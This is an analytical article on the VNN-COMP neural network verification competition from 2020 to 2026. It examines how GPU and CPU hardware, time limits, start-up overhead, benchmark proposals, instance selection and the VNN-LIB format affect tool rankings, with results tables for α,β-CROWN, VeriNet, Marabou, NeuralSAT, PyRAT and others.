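"Equal cost" only means that the hourly rent is about the same. The machines differ in computing power, memory, electricity use and purchase price. The rent also excludes software licences, and several of the 2026 entrants need one for Gurobi or MATLAB.

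Comparing verifiers on machines that rent for the same price helps an engineer choose which one to run in the cloud. It is less useful for comparing methods of proof, because a GPU is worth its rent only to a program that can batch its work. A verifier also gets much less speed from the same GPU if it uses 64-bit arithmetic and guards against rounding errors. ERAN's developers stated that 64-bit arithmetic is up to 16 times slower than 32-bit on some GPUs, and that their protection against rounding errors quadruples the number of operations.

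### The CPU verifier that came second in 2021

The clearest test would be to run the same version of a verifier on the same instances with and without a GPU. The competition's results don't include such a comparison, because each entrant's results come from one type of machine. The speed-up that Wang and colleagues reported for β-CROWN combines the effects of better bounds and a GPU, so it doesn't settle the question either.

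The 2021 results come closest to a fair test because VeriNet, a strong verifier from Imperial College London, ran without a GPU that year. It computes linear bounds, passes them to a linear program and splits the problem when the result is inconclusive. VeriNet came second with 705.0 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 779.7. ERAN and the University of Oxford's OVAL both had GPUs but scored lower, with 643.4 and 581.8 points.

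Marabou also ran without a GPU in 2021 and scored 339.0. The organisers offered only one CPU machine that year, so Marabou, a logical solver, and VeriNet, a linear-bound verifier, can be compared on the same hardware. Marabou scored on six of the eight benchmarks, and the three tools solved the following numbers of instances on those six.

| Benchmark (2021) | α,β-CROWN, GPU | VeriNet, CPU | Marabou, CPU |
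|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 185 | 185 | 183 |
| cifar10-resnet (residual image networks) | 58 | 48 | 39 |
| eran (digit classifiers) | 61 | 49 | 19 |
| marabou-cifar10 (image classifiers) | 53 | 52 | 29 |
| mnistfc (digit classifiers) | 70 | 60 | 54 |
| oval21 (image classifiers) | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Total | 441 | 407 | 330 |

VeriNet solved 34 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN. Marabou solved 77 fewer than VeriNet, although both ran on the same type of machine. This second gap is more than two-thirds of the total difference between α,β-CROWN and Marabou.

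Two of the benchmarks make Marabou's proof method look worse than it was. Half of the eran instances use a network with sigmoid activations, which Marabou's developers didn't list as supported. On marabou-cifar10, Marabou solved instances only by finding counterexamples, and the other two tools solved nearly all of theirs the same way, so the results mostly compare attacks. Without these two benchmarks, the totals are 327 for α,β-CROWN, 306 for VeriNet and 282 for Marabou.

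Neither gap can be attributed to a single cause. α,β-CROWN and VeriNet use different bounds as well as different chips, and Marabou was already a mixed design that tightened its bounds with a linear-bound method and ran Gurobi on some of its processors. The comparison is also five years old. Still, it is evidence that linear-bound search was ahead of the best-known logical solver even without a GPU, though by less than the final scores suggest.

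That year's time bonus made hardware matter more. On verivital, a benchmark of digit classifiers with pooling layers, VeriNet, OVAL and ERAN each solved 58 instances. OVAL and ERAN, which used GPUs, were fastest or tied for fastest on nearly all of them, while VeriNet was not fastest on any. OVAL scored 98.6, ERAN 98.4 and VeriNet 82.4, so VeriNet lost about 16 points only because it was slower.

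On ACAS Xu, the speed bonus favoured a CPU tool. nnenum, Stony Brook University's verifier, ran without a GPU and solved 185 instances, the same number as α,β-CROWN. It was faster and scored 100, while α,β-CROWN scored 90.7 and came sixth on that benchmark.

### What the 2025 and 2026 entries add

PyRAT evidently didn't need a GPU to finish in the top three. It came third in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues list it on the m5, without a GPU, and it finished ahead of CORA and NNV, which ran on GPU machines. It came third again in 2026, when Ladner and colleagues list it on the g5.

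But PyRAT's unchanged place doesn't show how much the GPU added. Its code had changed, and the number of ranked verifiers had grown from seven to thirteen. NeuralSAT had also finished above PyRAT in 2025, then fell below it because of penalties. The 2025 hardware is in some doubt too. PyRAT's own description for that year mentions "fast GPU computation" on larger ReLU networks, but the m5 has no GPU, so either PyRAT competed without that feature or the table lists the wrong machine.

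No complete verifier with broad support ran on the CPU machine in 2026, so we can't tell from the results how well one would have done. The top eight entrants all used a GPU machine. The three entrants without a GPU were SuperSimple, nnenum and SobolBox, which finished 9th, 11th and 12th. But SuperSimple leaves out branching on purpose, SobolBox searches by sampling, and nnenum's developers listed only 12 benchmarks.

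SuperSimple used linear bounds without a GPU or a branching search, and its results show that these added very little on two benchmarks. On malbeware, a benchmark of malware classifiers, it solved 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On cora, a benchmark of image classifiers, it solved 147, while the best tools solved 152.

A GPU machine didn't guarantee a good result either. CORA finished 6th, Bright 7th, n2v (the Python successor to NNV) 8th, ACT 10th and Agate 13th. Bright was strong on the benchmarks it entered, so its rank mostly reflects its limited coverage.

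Agate is a better test of what a GPU can do with loose bounds. It splits the inputs and uses interval arithmetic, as in the four-column example. The bug in its counterexamples explains its penalties, but it also proved only 85 of the 139 unsat instances on ACAS Xu. Without a GPU, nnenum proved all 139, so Agate's GPU didn't make up for its loose bounds on that benchmark.

The machine listed for a tool can be misleading. NNV's team chose the g5, but only one of NNV's methods uses the GPU, and that method gives probabilistic guarantees instead of proofs. Everything else runs on the CPU, so NNV's fifth place in 2026 is closer to a CPU result than a GPU result. NNV had 32 virtual processors for most of its work, and the m5 would have given it 64.

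### Who sets the time limits

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance. The limits for one benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, so a proposer can choose a few long instances, such as six of an hour each, or many short ones, such as 100 of 3.6 minutes each.

ACAS Xu has 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, a total of almost exactly six hours. Safenlp has 1,080 instances with a limit of 20 seconds each, which is also six hours. Cifar100 has 200 instances with a limit of 100 seconds each, or 5.6 hours. The α,β-CROWN team proposed cifar100, so entrants can also set time limits.

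Proposers chose their time limits for different reasons. The CORA team set short limits, about 30 seconds on average, to encourage fast verification. The traffic-sign benchmark's proposers chose 480 seconds because 45 instances of that length fill the six hours. For relusplitter, which rewrites existing networks to make them harder to verify, the proposers used past results to reduce the original limits, then tripled the reduced limits for the rewritten networks.

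The organisers don't apply the cap strictly. In 2026 the time limits for linearizenn, a benchmark of aircraft-taxiing controllers, added up to 15.0 hours, an average of 900 seconds per instance. Those for ml4acopf, which concerns power grids, added up to 11.5 hours, an average of 600 seconds per instance.

Cost is one reason to keep the limits short. The 2026 limits add up to 147.5 hours over both tracks. At $3 an hour, a verifier that used all of that time would cost the organisers about $440 to run, and thirteen would cost about $5,750. Limits ten times as long would make the maximum bill ten times as high. Ladner and colleagues describe the rental bill as a growing burden, and in 2026 the organisers published their evaluation platform so that teams could test on their own servers.

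### Would slower verifiers catch up with more time?

The 2026 results don't show CPU tools doing better on benchmarks with longer time limits, which we would expect if short limits were the main reason for the GPU tools' lead. The table compares the number of instances α,β-CROWN solved with the highest number solved by any of the three tools without a GPU.

| Benchmark (2026) | Average limit | α,β-CROWN | Best tool without a GPU |
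|---|---|---|---|
| safenlp | 20 s | 1,080 | 841 (nnenum) |
| cora | 30 s | 152 | 147 (SuperSimple) |
| cifar100 | 100 s | 160 | 33 (SuperSimple) |
| ACAS Xu | 116 s | 186 | 183 (nnenum) |
| collins-rul-cnn (aircraft maintenance) | about 350 s | 62 | 62 (nnenum) |
| ml4acopf | 600 s | 68 | 17 (SuperSimple) |
| linearizenn | 900 s | 60 | 60 (nnenum, SobolBox) |
| vggnet16 (large image network) | about 1,200 s | 18 | none |

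The CPU tools came within five instances of the GPU tools on cora, which had a 30-second limit, but were 51 behind on ml4acopf, which had a 600-second limit. The type of network seems to matter more than the time limit. Part of ml4acopf's network computes trigonometric functions, and vggnet16 is very large. The comparison is limited, though, because the three CPU entrants were weak.

Running times on individual instances give a better idea of what extra time would do. For each benchmark, Ladner and colleagues include a cactus plot, which shows how many instances each tool solves as the time allowed increases. More time would probably help a tool that was still solving instances just before the limit, but probably wouldn't help much if the tool had solved its last instance long before. The published times for ACAS Xu contain examples of both.

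The time limit was 116 seconds. NNV proved 130 of the 139 unsat instances, and at most three of those proofs took longer than 46 seconds. Bright proved 133. At least seven of its proofs took more than 50 seconds, and one took 107. More time would probably help Bright, which searches on a GPU, more than NNV, which mostly uses the CPU.

nnenum would lose from a shorter limit. It proved all 139 instances, but at least six proofs took more than 30 seconds, including one that took 77.5. PyRAT proved that same instance in 1.93 seconds on its GPU machine. With a 30-second limit, nnenum would have scored lower and PyRAT would have kept all its proofs. At 116 seconds they proved the same number, so the limit on this benchmark was long enough for a good CPU verifier.

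nnenum was also faster than every other tool on at least 48 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. It needed about a second or less on each of them, and often only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. On many of these α,β-CROWN took about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds. An easy instance may need few subproblems or none, which leaves little for a GPU to process in parallel. A GPU becomes more useful when the search grows, as long as the bounds are good enough for it to finish.

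More time would help the leading tools too. On the hard image classifiers that Kaulen proposed in 2026, α,β-CROWN solved two instances that no other tool solved, taking 298 and 481 seconds. It would have solved neither under a 240-second limit. NeuralSAT had enough time to finish a proof that took it 531 seconds, compared with 181 for α,β-CROWN and 75.3 for Vibecheck. All three ran on the same type of GPU machine.

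Brix and colleagues explain why extra time often achieves little on hard problems. The running time of branch-and-bound grows exponentially with the number of splits needed along a branch. Splitting every branch once more doubles the number of subproblems and the running time, so twice the time allows only one more level of splitting.

The same calculation applies to faster hardware. If a GPU made a verifier, say, 100 times faster, the verifier could search between six and seven levels deeper in the same time, because 2⁶ is 64 and 2⁷ is 128. To reach that depth on the CPU, it would need almost three hours for an instance that now has a limit of 100 seconds. A modest extension of the time limit therefore wouldn't cancel a large hardware advantage on a problem that needs a deep search.

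Each instance has its own time limit, so a verifier gains nothing by giving up early. Brix and colleagues suggested a single time limit for a whole benchmark, which would reward a tool for skipping instances it is unlikely to solve and spending the time on others. That might help a solver that selects instances well, whether or not it uses a GPU.

### How the organisers treat start-up time

A verifier may need several seconds to load its libraries and get access to a GPU before it starts verifying. The organisers measure this overhead by running each tool on trivial networks and taking its shortest run time.

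In 2021 the organisers subtracted each tool's startup overhead from its running times before awarding the time bonus. ERAN took 7.1 seconds to start with the GPU but only 3.7 in the CPU mode it used for two benchmarks. Subtracting the shorter time from every result left 3.4 seconds of overhead in each GPU run. With that overhead included, ERAN scored 581.1, just behind OVAL with 582.0. When the organisers subtracted the right overhead for each mode, ERAN scored 643.4 and OVAL 581.8. They gave both tools third place.

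Since the time bonus ended, the organisers have used each tool's startup overhead only to adjust the time limits. In 2026 this overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 for ACT, with α,β-CROWN at 5.6. Without the adjustment, ACT would lose more than half of its 20 seconds on each safenlp instance, and α,β-CROWN more than a quarter. The adjustment therefore helps tools that start slowly, but these aren't always GPU tools. CORA started in 1.0 second on a machine with a GPU, while SobolBox took 7.4 seconds on a machine without one.

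The running times in the 2026 results evidently exclude this overhead, since many of α,β-CROWN's times are shorter than its start-up time. On one ACAS Xu instance the listed times are 1.42 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 0.24 for nnenum. With start-up included, they would be about 7.0 and 1.1 seconds.

Which figures are more useful depends on how many properties an engineer needs to check. Someone who checks a single property has to wait for the program to start. Someone who checks hundreds of properties of the same network could load it once and spread the loading time over all of them. VNN-COMP restarts the verifier for every instance, so it doesn't test the second case. Brix and colleagues proposed giving tools batches of properties, and Ladner and colleagues still list batch processing among the ideas for future competitions.

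## Who chooses the benchmarks, and what do they test?

A benchmark's proposer chooses its networks, properties and instances, as well as its time limits. In 2026, teams that had entered a verifier proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of those. These choices gave tools with a strong search an advantage over tools that only compute quick bounds, but they don't seem to have helped α,β-CROWN against its closest rival.

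### From proposal to vote

In 2021 each team could propose one benchmark. In 2022 a team could submit or endorse up to two, which let companies propose benchmarks without entering a verifier, according to Brix and colleagues' review of the first three competitions. Random instances also became mandatory that year, so teams could still tune their tools to the networks but not to the exact instances.

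Anyone can now propose a benchmark. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) invited members of a mailing list to enter a tool or propose a benchmark. The planned deadlines were 8 May for new benchmarks, 29 May for the vote and 30 June for finished tools, which left teams between seven and eight weeks to adapt to a new benchmark. The team that proposes a benchmark can start earlier because it already has the networks.

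Only participants with a tool can vote on the benchmarks. Since 2024, a benchmark has gone into the regular track if at least half of them voted for it, and into the extended track if it received fewer votes but at least one. In the three editions since then, every benchmark has received at least one vote.

Participants have a reason to vote for benchmarks that their own verifiers support, but in 2026 some must have voted for benchmarks on which their own tools then scored nothing. Only three of the 13 verifiers solved any traffic-sign instance, and only four solved any instance of vggnet16 or of lsnc_relu, which concerns the stability of drone controllers. All three benchmarks still won enough votes for the regular track.

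Six of the nine organisers who wrote the 2026 competition report were also on at least one entrant's team: Tobias Ladner (CORA), Konstantin Kaulen (SuperSimple), Stanley Bak (nnenum and Vibecheck), ThanhVu Nguyen (NeuralSAT), and Taylor Johnson and Ben Wooding (NNV and n2v). None of the nine was on the team of the winner, α,β-CROWN, so this overlap doesn't obviously help it. The link was closer in 2024, because the first author of that year's report, Christopher Brix, had helped to develop α,β-CROWN, although the team stated that he didn't work directly on any of the competition's benchmarks. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the scores.

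The descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected show where the 2026 regular benchmarks came from.

| Proposer | Regular benchmarks in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN team | cifar100, lsnc_relu, nn4sys (with Northeastern University), soundnessbench, tinyimagenet, vit, yolo | 7 |
| Stony Brook University (nnenum, Vibecheck) | cgan, linearizenn, vggnet16 | 3 |
| CORA team | cora | 1 |
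| George Mason University (NeuralSAT) | relusplitter | 1 |
| Konstantin Kaulen (SuperSimple) | challenging certified training | 1 |
| People without a tool in 2026 | cersyve, collins-rul-cnn, dist_shift, metaroom, ml4acopf, safenlp, sat_relu, tllverifybench, traffic signs | 9 |
| No proposer given | ACAS Xu, malbeware | 2 |

The Marabou team proposed dist_shift, so that solver's developers still have a benchmark in a competition they no longer enter.

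### From digit classifiers to power grids

The next table counts each benchmark once, by the network's task, not its architecture. It covers all 2020 benchmarks, the scored 2021 benchmarks and the regular track from 2024 onwards. A benchmark counts as synthetic if its proposers generated or rewrote the networks or properties to test verifiers, instead of taking them from an application.

| Type | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
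|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-classifier robustness | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Other image tasks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Control and aerospace | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Computer systems and power | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Language | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthetic tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |

Image classifiers made up 80% of the benchmarks in 2020 and 38% in 2026. Their share in 2022 is harder to determine because Brix and colleagues count 12 scored benchmarks but describe only 11, of which six or seven were image classifiers.

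The 2025 column is based on an inference. Ladner and colleagues give two conflicting lists of the 2026 tracks. One has 24 regular benchmarks and matches the results. The other has 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, the same totals that Kaulen and colleagues give for 2025, so it is probably left over from that year.

If so, seven of the eight benchmarks that joined the regular track in 2026 had been in the extended track a year earlier: lsnc_relu, ml4acopf, relusplitter, traffic signs, vggnet16, vit and yolo. The eighth, challenging certified training, was new. α,β-CROWN beat NeuralSAT by an average of 42 points on these eight and 18 on the other 16, so more than half of its lead comes from benchmarks that the participants added that year.

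Some benchmarks fit more than one type. Relusplitter counts as synthetic here, but it starts from both aircraft controllers and image classifiers. The next table sorts the 2026 benchmarks by whether they classify images and puts such cases in a group of their own.

| Group (2026 regular track) | Benchmarks | Instances | Inputs per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (8) | challenging certified training, cifar100, cora, metaroom, tinyimagenet, traffic signs, vggnet16, vit | 1,003 | 784 to about 150,000 |
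| Not image classifiers (11) | ACAS Xu, cersyve, cgan, collins-rul-cnn, linearizenn, lsnc_relu, ml4acopf, nn4sys, safenlp, sat_relu, tllverifybench | 1,896 | 1 to 800 |
| Mixed (5) | dist_shift, malbeware, relusplitter, soundnessbench, yolo | 474 | 5 to about 12,000 |

Each benchmark in the mixed group is there for a different reason. Dist_shift joins an image generator to a digit classifier, and malbeware uses convolutional networks to classify malware. Soundnessbench uses convolutional networks, but its tasks are artificial. Yolo locates objects in an image instead of classifying the whole image.

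The groups also differ in how many inputs their networks have. Six of the 11 benchmarks outside image classification have networks with six inputs or fewer, few enough for a verifier to split effectively, while every image classifier has at least 784.

Some benchmarks based on demanding applications test only small networks. In safenlp, a language model turns each sentence into a vector, but the verifier examines only a classifier with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units. The α,β-CROWN team replaced most of the object detector in yolo with a much smaller network. It also limited its vision transformers to two or three layers, which classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. These benchmarks show whether a verifier can handle a type of network, but they provide little evidence about networks of the size that companies deploy.

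### The seven benchmarks from the winning team

α,β-CROWN scored 100 on all 17 regular benchmarks that its team didn't propose. Every point it dropped in 2026 was on a benchmark of its own: 38.5 on vit, 17.0 on soundnessbench and 0.6 on tinyimagenet.

| Average benchmark score, 2026 | The team's seven | The other 17 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| PyRAT | 54.4 | 84.3 |
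| NeuralSAT | 50.4 | 80.7 |

However, α,β-CROWN's average lead over PyRAT and over NeuralSAT was more than twice as large on its team's seven benchmarks as on the rest. The team may have had an advantage on these because teams naturally propose networks that their own research covers. The vit benchmark, for instance, came from the team's work on verifying networks with more general activation functions.

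Vibecheck scored slightly higher than α,β-CROWN on the seven benchmarks, which suggests that any advantage isn't specific to the team. But both tools optimise linear bounds and search on a GPU, so the benchmarks could still favour that kind of method. Removing all seven would leave the top four in the same order and widen α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck from 65.4 to 67.6 points.

Other teams had no clear advantage on their own benchmarks either. CORA solved 140 instances of its own benchmark, and the best tools solved 152. NeuralSAT solved 108 of the 120 relusplitter instances, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them.

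### How proposers choose the instances

For the vit benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team started with a standard set of test images. It removed instances for which a gradient attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and those that plain CROWN-style bounds could easily prove. It then picked 100 of the remaining instances at random for each of the two networks.

The team also filtered cifar100 to remove instances that plain CROWN could prove, and used a similar procedure for tinyimagenet. As a result, SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN bounds, proved no instances in either benchmark, though it found 33 counterexamples on cifar100 and 35 on tinyimagenet. It also solved no vit instances.

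This filter could bias a comparison between methods in two directions. It removes instances that CROWN proves immediately, even if a logical solver would time out on them, and keeps instances that are hard for CROWN but easy for a logical solver. Both effects help the logical solver. But the remaining proofs favour GPU-batched branch-and-bound, because they involve large networks, need more than a quick bound and must finish within 100 seconds.

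The team used CROWN while training the cifar100 networks, which plausibly makes them easier for verifiers that compute similar bounds. It also kept only two of the four networks from the 2022 version, both medium-sized. These choices are defensible, because a benchmark that no tool can solve cannot be used to rank tools. But which networks are solvable depends on the methods that proposers already have.

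Removing all known counterexamples from a benchmark leaves no way to catch a verifier that wrongly reports a proof. The α,β-CROWN team warns that vit may not reveal soundness problems for this reason, and Brix and colleagues suggested requiring every benchmark to include some instances with counterexamples. ACT's 200 reported proofs on vit may all be correct, but the competition had no way to test them. For cifar100, the α,β-CROWN team deliberately kept about 18% of instances with counterexamples.

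Kaulen used α,β-CROWN itself to select the instances for the challenging certified training benchmark. He trained six image classifiers with a method that makes networks easier to verify. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and sorted them by running time.

| α,β-CROWN's time in the earlier runs | Instances chosen per network | Total |
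|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| Timeout | 3 | 18 |

Timeouts were 5% of the 60,000 properties but make up 30% of the benchmark. This puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, since Kaulen chose 18 instances because α,β-CROWN had failed on them. Another verifier could improve its standing against α,β-CROWN by solving some of those.

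The other 42 instances bias the selection the opposite way, in favor of α,β-CROWN, which had already solved all of them within 1,000 seconds. The selection did not guarantee this for any other tool. In the competition, where the time limit averaged 360 seconds, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. Sampling by the running times of several verifiers would have been fairer.

Some benchmarks reward finding counterexamples more than proving properties. Of the 152 cora instances that the best tools solved, 127 had counterexamples. On the traffic sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any property. The 100 points that α,β-CROWN gained over NeuralSAT there therefore reflect a better attack and don't measure which tool is better at proving properties.

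The proposers of ml4acopf, by contrast, adjusted the input changes and the allowed error until a simple gradient attack no longer found counterexamples easily. The best tools found counterexamples in only six of its 69 instances.

### How well the benchmarks separate the tools

Brix and colleagues advise proposers to avoid benchmarks that every tool can solve completely or that no tool can solve at all. Kaulen built SuperSimple partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy. It computes bounds first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones, but it never branches.

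SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 46%. That figure makes the competition look easier than it is, because 823 of those instances came from safenlp. Without safenlp, it solved 32%. Its average across the 24 benchmarks, weighted equally, was 29%.

It also found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Bounds without branching are therefore still not enough for most of the proofs.

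By Kaulen's standard, malbeware is the clearest case of a benchmark that is almost too easy to be useful, since SuperSimple missed only one of its instances. Other benchmarks are too hard for SuperSimple but too easy to separate stronger tools. Nine verifiers, including the unsound SobolBox, scored 100 on linearizenn, and seven did on collins-rul-cnn. The top four verifiers all scored 100 on those two benchmarks and on dist_shift and tllverifybench, so these benchmarks didn't affect how the four ranked against each other.

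α,β-CROWN has little left to solve outside image networks. It completed 13 of the 24 benchmarks and missed one instance on each of four others. The remaining seven account for 205 of its 209 unsolved instances:

- vit: 77
- cifar100: 40
- cora: 28
- tinyimagenet: 23
- challenging certified training: 22
- traffic signs: 9
- yolo: 6

All seven involve images. Among the 11 benchmarks outside image classification, α,β-CROWN left only two instances unsolved. A new logical solver could hardly outscore it there, because a faster correct answer earns no extra points. The solver could still show that it matched α,β-CROWN, and those benchmarks do distinguish weaker tools from stronger ones. On nn4sys, for example, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances, while NeuralSAT proved 121.

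Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, who proposed relusplitter, complain that many existing instances are too easy or too hard for modern verifiers and that the networks lack variety. Their program makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes, by turning stable ReLUs into unstable ones. A ReLU is stable if its input keeps the same sign for every allowed input to the network, so a verifier never has to split it into cases.

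A small example shows how such a rewrite can work. Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is stable and simply returns z. But the same value can also come from two other ReLUs:

```
z = 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z)
```

At z = 1 this gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and at z = 3 it gives 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. The function hasn't changed, but z − 2 and 2 − z can each be positive or negative, so the verifier now has two uncertain ReLUs where it had none before.

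The rewritten networks were still too easy for the leaders, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which each solved all 120 instances. The networks separated the other tools better, with PyRAT solving 94, Bright 82 and NNV 57.

### What VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express

The file format also influences what the competition tests. A property written in VNN-LIB 1.0 can limit a network's inputs and outputs and combine these limits with "and" and "or". The format cannot describe trigonometric functions, or properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network. Proposers often got around this by building part of the property into the network.

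The linearizenn benchmark checks that a controller's output stays close to a linear function of its input. The proposers couldn't write this comparison between input and output in VNN-LIB 1.0, so they added a connection that carries the input values past the network to its output, then a linear layer that combines the two.

Suppose the property for the small network with two inputs is y ≥ x₁ − 7, which relates the output to an input. A proposer can add an output r = y − x₁ to the network and ask whether r ≥ −7. The network now computes the difference, so the property only limits an output.

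The workaround had a larger effect on ml4acopf. Its original networks use only matrix multiplications and ReLUs to predict how to run a power grid. Checking the predictions against the physics of alternating current requires sines and cosines, which the format couldn't express, so the proposers added a second part to each network that calculates how badly a prediction violates the physical limits. A verifier that supports only piecewise linear networks could handle the original networks but can't handle the expanded ones.

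Proposers made other changes to suit the format or the tools:

- **nn4sys:** One database system originally used a tree of small networks, in which the output of one selects the next. Verifiers couldn't handle this selection step, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead.
- **tllverifybench:** The networks naturally have several parallel paths. The proposer stacked these into ordinary layers that more tools could read, which produced large matrices consisting mostly of zeros.
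- **metaroom:** The original question concerned a small camera movement along or around one axis. The benchmark gives each pixel its own range instead, so it also includes images that no camera movement could produce.

These changes may have removed one of the advantages of logical solvers. SMT solvers work directly with constraints that relate inputs, outputs and several copies of a network. But once the property is part of the network, a bound-propagation tool can treat it as a few more layers.

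Version 2.0 removes many of these limits, but it had little effect on the official ranking in 2026. All 24 regular benchmarks were also available in version 1.0. Only four benchmarks, all in the extended track, required version 2.0. Two of them were new sets of questions about ACAS Xu networks. On one of these sets, isomorphic_acasxu, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. NeuralSAT entered only the regular track, so the 2026 results don't show how its logical design would handle properties that need the new format.

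## Who entered and who won, from 2020 to 2026?

α,β-CROWN has won every edition that had a ranking, but the tools behind it have changed a great deal. Marabou, the best-known logical solver, came second in 2023 and third in 2024, and it is missing from the two editions since. NeuralSAT, whose search also comes from SMT solving, has finished anywhere from second to last. Anyone who wants to compare logical solvers with GPU search therefore has to look at who entered as well as who won.

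### The leading places

The table labels each tool by its core method. "Bounds" means bound propagation, usually with branch-and-bound, and "reachability" means computing a set that contains every output a network can produce. "Logical" means a logical decision procedure, and "hybrid" means NeuralSAT's mix of logical search and computed bounds. Scores are for 2021, 2025 and 2026.

| Edition | Leading places |
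|---|---|
| 2020 | No ranking |
| 2021 | 1. α,β-CROWN (bounds), 779.7; 2. VeriNet (bounds), 705.0; joint 3. ERAN (bounds), 643.4, and OVAL (bounds), 581.8 |
| 2022 | 1. α,β-CROWN (bounds); 2. MN-BaB (bounds); 3. VeriNet (bounds) |
| 2023 | 1. α,β-CROWN (bounds); 2. Marabou (logical); 3. PyRAT (reachability); 4. NeuralSAT (hybrid) |
| 2024 | 1. α,β-CROWN (bounds); 2. PyRAT (reachability); 3. Marabou (logical); 4. nnenum (reachability) |
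| 2025 | 1. α,β-CROWN (bounds), 1,566.9; 2. NeuralSAT (hybrid), 1,430.2; 3. PyRAT (reachability), 1,228.4; 4. CORA (reachability), 987.2 |
| 2026 | 1. α,β-CROWN (bounds), 2,344.0; 2. Vibecheck (bounds), 2,278.6; 3. PyRAT (reachability), 1,813.6; 4. NeuralSAT (hybrid), 1,725.5 |

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), ranked seven verifiers. Later reports ranked eight in 2024 (Brix and colleagues), seven in 2025 (Kaulen and colleagues) and thirteen in 2026 (Ladner and colleagues). An eighth team submitted a tool in 2025 but withdrew during the evaluation. The thirteen tools in 2026 came from eleven teams, because Stony Brook and Vanderbilt universities each entered two.

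The 2025 scores in the table come from the official scoring without numerical tolerance. With the tolerance, the top four tools ranked in the same order and scored 1,600.0, 1,360.1, 1,218.5 and 954.6. α,β-CROWN's 1,600.0 was the highest score possible.

The labels are rough because most of these tools mix methods. PyRAT and CORA enclose outputs in zonotopes but also split the problem when the enclosure is too loose. nnenum's developers added CROWN-like bounds to their reachability tool in 2023. α,β-CROWN has kept the same label, but its team extended the branching to activation functions other than ReLU in 2023 and added a procedure in 2025 that removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample. The team reported that this procedure reduced total running time by more than half on some control problems.

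### Why totals from different years are not comparable

α,β-CROWN's total tripled between 2021 and 2026. Most of that increase has nothing to do with the verifier, because the number of scored benchmarks tripled as well. Dividing each total by the highest possible one removes this effect.

| Share of the highest possible total | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored benchmarks | 8 | 16 | 24 |
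| First place | 97.5% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Second place | 88.1% | 89.4% | 94.9% |
| Third place | 80.4% | 76.8% | 75.6% |
| Fourth place (joint third in 2021) | 72.7% | 61.7% | 71.9% |

Comparing raw totals across years can be misleading. NeuralSAT earned 295.3 more points in 2026 than in 2025, but it fell from second place to fourth and its share dropped from 89.4% to 71.9%. CORA earned 68.3 more points but fell from fourth to sixth.

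The shares are not fully comparable either. The benchmarks differ from year to year, a new entrant can lower everyone else's score, and the 2021 scores include a bonus for speed. The bonus was gone by 2023, when Brix and colleagues first listed the 150-point penalty. The points for a correct answer and the penalty for an incorrect one have therefore stayed the same over the last four editions, which include Marabou's two best results.

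### Marabou's record

Marabou scored 339.0 in 2021, 42% of the possible total. In 2023 it finished second and PyRAT finished third, both on machines without a GPU. They placed ahead of NeuralSAT, which had one.

As in 2021, Marabou combined constraint solving with computed bounds. On the vit benchmark, it computed bounds and then passed the whole problem to Gurobi, so a good result there would have shown little about logical search.

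Covering more benchmarks probably helped Marabou as well. The 2023 edition had ten scored benchmarks and four unscored ones. Marabou's developers listed ten benchmarks, including vit, the power-grid networks of ml4acopf and the very large image network vggnet16. PyRAT's developers listed eight, and the nnenum and NNV teams listed six each. NeuralSAT's developers also listed ten, so the number of benchmarks cannot explain why Marabou beat it.

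FastBATLLNN, from the University of California, Irvine, came last that year, but a low place doesn't necessarily mean a weak method. The tool handles only one special type of network, the two-level lattice, so it could enter just one benchmark and earn at most 100 of the 1,000 possible points. On those networks, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if the number of inputs is fixed.

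In 2024 Marabou came third, again without a GPU. Its entry repeats the 2023 description and gives the same commit, so it may have run year-old code. Or the team may have copied the old entry without updating it. The description still discusses a problem on vit, a benchmark the team no longer listed.

Marabou does not appear in the participant lists for 2025 or 2026, which include no reason for its absence. Haoze Wu, listed first on Marabou's team in 2023 and 2024, remained involved in the competition as a co-author of the organisers' reports for 2025 and 2026.

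In 2024, its last appearance, Marabou finished ahead of NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV and CORA, four of the seven tools ranked in 2025. That doesn't show where it would have finished in 2025, because a tool can improve a great deal in a year, as NeuralSAT did when it rose from last place to second. But the rankings don't show GPU search overtaking Marabou either. α,β-CROWN was already ahead of it in 2021, and the only tool to pass it between 2023 and 2024 was PyRAT, which had no GPU.

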